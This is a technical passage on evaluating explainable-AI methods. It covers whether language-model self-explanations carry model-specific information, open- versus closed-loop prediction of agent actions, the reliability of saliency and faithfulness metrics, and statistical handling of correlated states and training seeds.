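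Mayne and colleagues measured gains of 11% to 37% for language models explaining their own answers. When they replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, 88% to 95% of the gain was preserved, depending on the model family. They see the rest as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain came from information that another model could supply, so beating a no-explanation baseline does not show that an explanation is specific to the model it describes. The two models may also have had the same reasons for their answer. CRAFTER-XAI-Bench would allow a similar swap in states where two of its policies choose the same action.

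An average gain can also hide misleading explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five evaluators to the wrong prediction. In one case, a model explained its choice to drive straight on by citing a principle of not actively intervening, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

#### Unusual preferences

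General knowledge is less useful for predicting the actions of policies with planted preferences. On three familiar tabular datasets, including medical and credit records, Kim and colleagues' language model without tools scored 0.74 (chance was 0.5), higher than any other method, although it had no access to the classifiers. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX scored 0.71. On Crafter, where an ordinary player's reasons may not apply to Pacifist or Item Hoarder, the language model without tools scored only 0.14.

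#### States where explanations disagree

A wrong explanation can also predict perfectly in familiar states. The tank controller uses the pump display, but an explanation that says it uses the flow gauge would still predict all its actions in those states. The mistake shows only in states where the wrong explanation and the correct one predict different actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested language-model predictions in states of this kind. Their agents followed either a Rescue strategy, which clears rubble as soon as possible, or a Search strategy, which explores every room first. In some states both strategies choose the same action now but different actions at the next step. The scores are for predicting that next action, with 20 samples each:

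| Agent's strategy | Explanation from decision path | Explanation from sampled states and actions | Explanation from neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Search | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The language model tended to respond as if the agent was following Rescue. This was correct for a Rescue agent, so all three kinds of explanation looked good. Only the test with the Search agent showed that the decision path supplied information about the policy.

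### From one action to a whole rollout

All of these action tests are open-loop. The CRAFTER-XAI-Bench evaluator predicts one action after each edit, even for the question "What is the model's future plan?", so a high score does not show that the policy will carry out the plan.

If an evaluator predicts each action correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 in a row right is 36%. Running the predicted actions in the environment may also soon lead to states that the real policy never visits, where nobody has tested the explanation.

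Two wrong explanations of the original tank controller show that the same error at one step can have very different consequences. In the first, the controller releases the measured inflow and ignores the level. In the second, it releases 0.1 less than its true formula gives. In the settled tank, both lead an evaluator to predict a release of 1.0 instead of 1.1. If we run the tank on the predicted releases, the level settles at 0.4 under the second explanation, because the outflow still rises with the level. Under the first, the level rises by 0.1 at every step and passes a rim at 2 on the 19th step.

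Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem when fitting their decision tree by using DAgger, which adds states that the tree reaches to the training data, so that the tree also learns what the agent would do after the tree's own mistakes. However, the explanation given to the evaluator covers only the path for one state. When a Rescue agent was about to complete its current goal, the explanations identified its strategy and goal correctly in all 20 samples, but the language model predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time. With explanations based on neither the path nor the samples, it was right 65% of the time. A correct explanation of one action can therefore be a poor basis for predicting the next.

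In a closed-loop version of the test, the evaluator's predicted actions would control the simulator, and the evaluator would receive a new observation after each one. At every state reached, the tester would also query the real policy for its action without executing it. The tester would use the share of matching actions to find where the explanation fails, and compare the evaluator's return with the real policy's to see whether those failures affect performance.

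## How reliable the metrics themselves are

Two metrics can rank the same explainers in opposite orders, as masking and noise did on CartPole, so researchers have begun to test the metrics themselves. In terms borrowed from psychological testing, a metric is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. A water gauge that always reads too high by the same amount is reliable but not valid. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a metric can't be valid unless it is reliable, and that reliability can be tested without knowing the correct explanation.

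### Three kinds of reliability

Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on small photographs and made saliency maps for 10,000 test images, using four methods and an edge-detection filter as a baseline. They scored the maps with three metrics. The first deletes the most relevant pixels in order and averages the fall in the output. The second deletes the least relevant pixels in order, so a smaller fall is better. The third deletes one pixel at a time and correlates the falls with the pixels' values in the map.

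They checked each metric in three ways:

- Inter-rater reliability is high if the metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the images on which one saliency method scores well are also those on which the others score well.
- Internal consistency is high if different metrics agree about the same maps.

For inter-rater reliability, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

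α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge filter, the values were:

| Metric | Deleted pixels set to the mean | Deleted pixels set to random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
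| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

These figures describe one small classifier from 2019, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general estimate. A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed, because one saliency method may really be better on some images and worse on others. Averaging over 10,000 images made the mean deletion scores precise, but they were poor predictors of which method would do best on the next image.

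Inter-method correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.67. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats a high value as desirable, but a value can also be high because some images lose their predicted class easily, whichever pixels the tester deletes. A metric that measured only this fragility and did not depend on the map would have an inter-method reliability of 1.

The metrics had poor internal consistency. The saliency methods ranked in opposite order depending on whether the most or least relevant pixels were deleted first, partly because deleting the least relevant first favoured maps that resembled edge detection. The value used to replace deleted pixels also affected the scores. For the first metric, scores with mean and random replacement correlated at only 0.58 to 0.77, depending on the saliency method.

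Huber and colleagues used a related criterion for their Atari agents. They chose the way of rescaling Q-values that gave the lowest standard deviation over 1,000 Pac-Man states. This criterion has a similar weakness, since a metric that always returned 1 would have a standard deviation of zero.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) combines two tests of a metric: whether its scores stay about the same after a minor disturbance, and whether they change after a severe one. The researchers checked these tests on two deliberately useless metrics, one that did not respond to disruption and one that returned random scores, and both did poorly, as they should have.

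### Tests against known answers

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four metrics, including infidelity, on decision trees. The researchers trained the trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, then explained the predictions for 2,000 more. Each explanation marked the pixels that the tree had checked, weighted by how well each check separated the training data. The researchers regarded these explanations as perfect, but no metric scored them as perfect, and the best was 30% off. They concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

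However, the explanations may not have been perfect, so a low score could be correct. A tree can check a pixel that has no effect on its answer, just as the tree for the on/off valve checks the inflow first. The weights also describe the whole training set rather than one prediction.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid this problem by comparing each explanation with a damaged copy of itself. The original doesn't need to be perfect for the copy to be worse. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, showing how the prediction changes with the feature's value, and made the damaged copy by either adding noise to the curves or shuffling the values along them. For the tank's level, the correct curve gives −0.5, 0 and 0.5 at levels of −1, 0 and 1, and a shuffled one might give 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

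The table shows, for each metric, the share of cases in which the original scored better, averaged over 13 datasets. Choosing at random would give 0.5. The noise is in multiples of each curve's standard deviation.

| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilding the model's predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
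| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the total importance of random groups of features with the effect of replacing them. The second metric, Selbæk and Hammer's own, adds up the curves and measures how well the total predicts the model's output on new data. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two.

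The shuffled explanations usually scored better on infidelity than the originals. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because shuffling leaves the sizes of the attributions intact and infidelity mostly tests size. A mismatch of units may also have contributed, because the small Gaussian perturbations they used require attributions that are slopes, but SHAP values are contributions.

Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated importance is on a few features. Noise tends to inflate the importance of some features at random, so the damaged explanations looked more concentrated and scored better on both metrics. Maximum sensitivity did well because these kinds of damage make explanations change more when the input changes slightly. If the damage had instead replaced every explanation with the same constant numbers, the damaged copies would have scored better on maximum sensitivity. Passing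 this test therefore shows only that a metric can detect the kinds of damage the test includes.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations in words. It builds on diagnosticity, the share of pairs of explanations in which a metric scores the more faithful one higher, and uses edited language models to create the pairs. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models with known mechanisms, including interactions, effects that cancel and sudden jumps in output. These models are meant for testing explainers, but they could also test metrics.

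Other recent work focuses on definitions. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025), a literature review, formally defines properties such as faithfulness and applies the definitions to LIME and SHAP. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) call current evaluation methods fragmented and hard to calibrate, and propose a single criterion that combines the existing perturbation tests. Defining a metric clearly makes it easier to test but doesn't show that its scores are correct.

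### Checks to run before ranking explainers

A metric for policies should pass four checks before anyone uses it to compare explainers.

A faithfulness metric should score a good explanation above random rankings. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports this comparison for sets of models that perform about equally well. On Californian house prices, a rank-based faithfulness score averaged 0.626 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME, compared with about 0 for random attributions. On wine quality, the scores were only 0.290 and 0.313. For images, the random rankings should produce masks shaped like the explanation's, because Song and colleagues found that a random rectangle scores far better than scattered pixels. The check is also weak when there are few features, since a random ranking of two inputs, as in the tank, is correct half the time.

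The score should also change when the policy does. To check this, a tester can keep the explanation fixed and replace the policy with one that has random weights. Sparseness can't pass this check because its formula doesn't include the policy, and neither can a score based only on task ground truth. But in a closed loop, a random policy may fail whatever the tester deletes, so the score could fall for that reason alone. It is better to add a second policy that performs as well as the original but uses different inputs. The two tank controllers are such a pair, since one uses the flow gauge and the other uses the pump display, but the test states must include some where the two readings don't match.

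The third check tests the metric against a known ranking of explanations. The tester damages a correct explanation by increasing amounts and checks that the scores get steadily worse. The damage should include errors in the order of the features' importance and in the size of their importance values, since the area under a deletion curve can't detect errors in size. For policies, it should also include errors of timing, such as giving a state the explanation from 100 steps earlier. A metric that can't distinguish that explanation from the correct one may still be useful for judging explanations of the policy's general behavior, but not explanations of single decisions.

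Finally, the ranking of explainers should stay the same when the replacement value changes. SARFA, for example, lost its lead on Pac-Man under a different replacement value. If the order reverses, the tester should report both results and state what each replacement represents.

### States that repeat each other

A test on 1,000 states sounds large, but successive states in a rollout are often nearly identical, and so are their scores. Let r be the correlation between the scores of neighbouring states. If the correlation falls to r² at two steps apart, r³ at three, and so on, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent states by a factor of about

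1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

so n states carry about as much information as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.95 and n = 1,000, this is 1,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 26. A confidence interval that treats the states as independent would be about six times too narrow.

The number of independent steps that a test is worth depends on the correlation between scores at different steps, not between states. To compare two explainers, the tester should use the difference between their scores at each step. If the unmeasured inflow to the tank varies independently from step to step, the level has a lag-one correlation of 0.5, and so does its contribution to the outflow, 0.5x. A thousand steps are then worth about 333 independent ones.

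The formula can fail if the correlation does not decay steadily, for example when a robot repeats the same phases. It also describes only one long run. All the states in an episode share a starting state, and one run may never reach some parts of the task. Ten states from each of 100 episodes usually give the tester more information than 1,000 consecutive states, for the same number of queries.

Huber and colleagues needed ten Pac-Man states for choosing each explainer's settings. They looked for a set on which 28 variants of one explainer would rank in the same order as on the full 1,000 states. The best sets came from an algorithm that forced the ten states to be as different from one another as possible. When the algorithm allowed similar states, it did worse than random selection.

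### Paired runs and units of analysis

Closed-loop scores also vary with the starting state, random events in the environment and the random seed used to train the policy. A tester can reduce the first two kinds of noise by pairing runs that share the same starting state and random events.

Suppose the tank's unmeasured inflow varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a negative value is a leak). If the controller reads the measured inflow as zero, the water settles 2 higher on average. When an intact run and an altered one have separate random inflows, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.8. When both runs have the same random inflows, the random parts cancel exactly, and the difference after ten steps is 2.00 in every pair. Most policies are not linear, so the noise will cancel only partly. Pairing also helps less if the two runs use their random numbers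 for different events, for instance when an enemy appears in only one of them. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence of random numbers reduces this problem.

To get a confidence interval, the tester can resample whole episodes:

1. Compute the difference between the two explainers' scores in each episode.
2. Draw the same number of episodes at random, with replacement, and average their differences.
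3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

This keeps correlated states together and gives every episode equal weight. Averaging over states would give more weight to long episodes, which in many games are the ones in which the agent survived.

The unit to resample depends on the claim:

| Claim | Unit to resample |
|---|---|
| Explanation A is better than B in this state | Repeated runs of the explainers and the metric |
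| Explainer A is better than B for this policy | Episodes |
| A is better than B for policies trained this way | Training seeds, then episodes within each |
| A is better than B across tasks | Tasks, keeping all the data from each together |

Kim and Park, for example, resampled their robot results by task.

More episodes can't make up for too few trained policies. With S training seeds and E episodes for each, the standard error of the average difference is

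√(a²/S + b²/(SE))

where a is the standard deviation between seeds and b is the standard deviation between episodes. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, then 5 seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 0.046. Ten times as many episodes lower it only to 0.045, but spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 seeds lowers it to 0.024. With only about five seeds, resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so the tester should also publish each seed's result.

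Selbæk and Hammer show that the choice of unit of analysis can change the conclusion. They compared two ways of drawing curves, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. Over all datasets, models and data splits, their average scores were 0.702 (95% interval 0.695 to 0.709) and 0.713 (0.706 to 0.720). These intervals suggest a small but real difference, but they cover only variation between splits, and the splits of a dataset share most of their training data. When they reduced the results to one value per dataset, the p-value for the difference was 0.78, so there was no evidence of a difference that would carry over to new datasets.

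### When metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement: researchers may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, test different claims that an explanation could make, or measure the same quantity with error. After analysing eight metrics for classifiers, they conclude that most of the differences arise because the metrics test different claims, as infidelity, deletion and insertion do.

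To find out which source is responsible for a particular disagreement, a tester can do the following:

1. Write down what each metric compares: the output, the altered inputs, the result that counts as good and the way it combines the comparisons. For a policy, add whether the run continues after the change, and for how long.
2. If the two descriptions match, the disagreement is an error. Collect more episodes or samples. Sampling error will shrink, but a bug or a bias will remain.
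3. If the descriptions differ, calculate both scores exactly for a policy with a known formula. If they still rank the explanations differently, the metrics answer different questions.
4. If they agree there but disagree on the trained policy, repeat the test with replacement values from states the policy has visited. If the disagreement disappears, unfamiliar inputs are a likely cause.

The last step is the least certain because the policy may also be simpler around the visited states. A real disagreement and a measurement error can also occur together.

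For the tank, the third step is enough to explain why open-loop deletion ranks the inflow first and long closed-loop runs rank the level first. Neither calculation uses sampling, so more data wouldn't make the rankings agree. An engineer who wants to know why the valve is releasing 1.1 now needs the open-loop ranking, and one who can afford a spare for only one gauge needs the closed-loop ranking.
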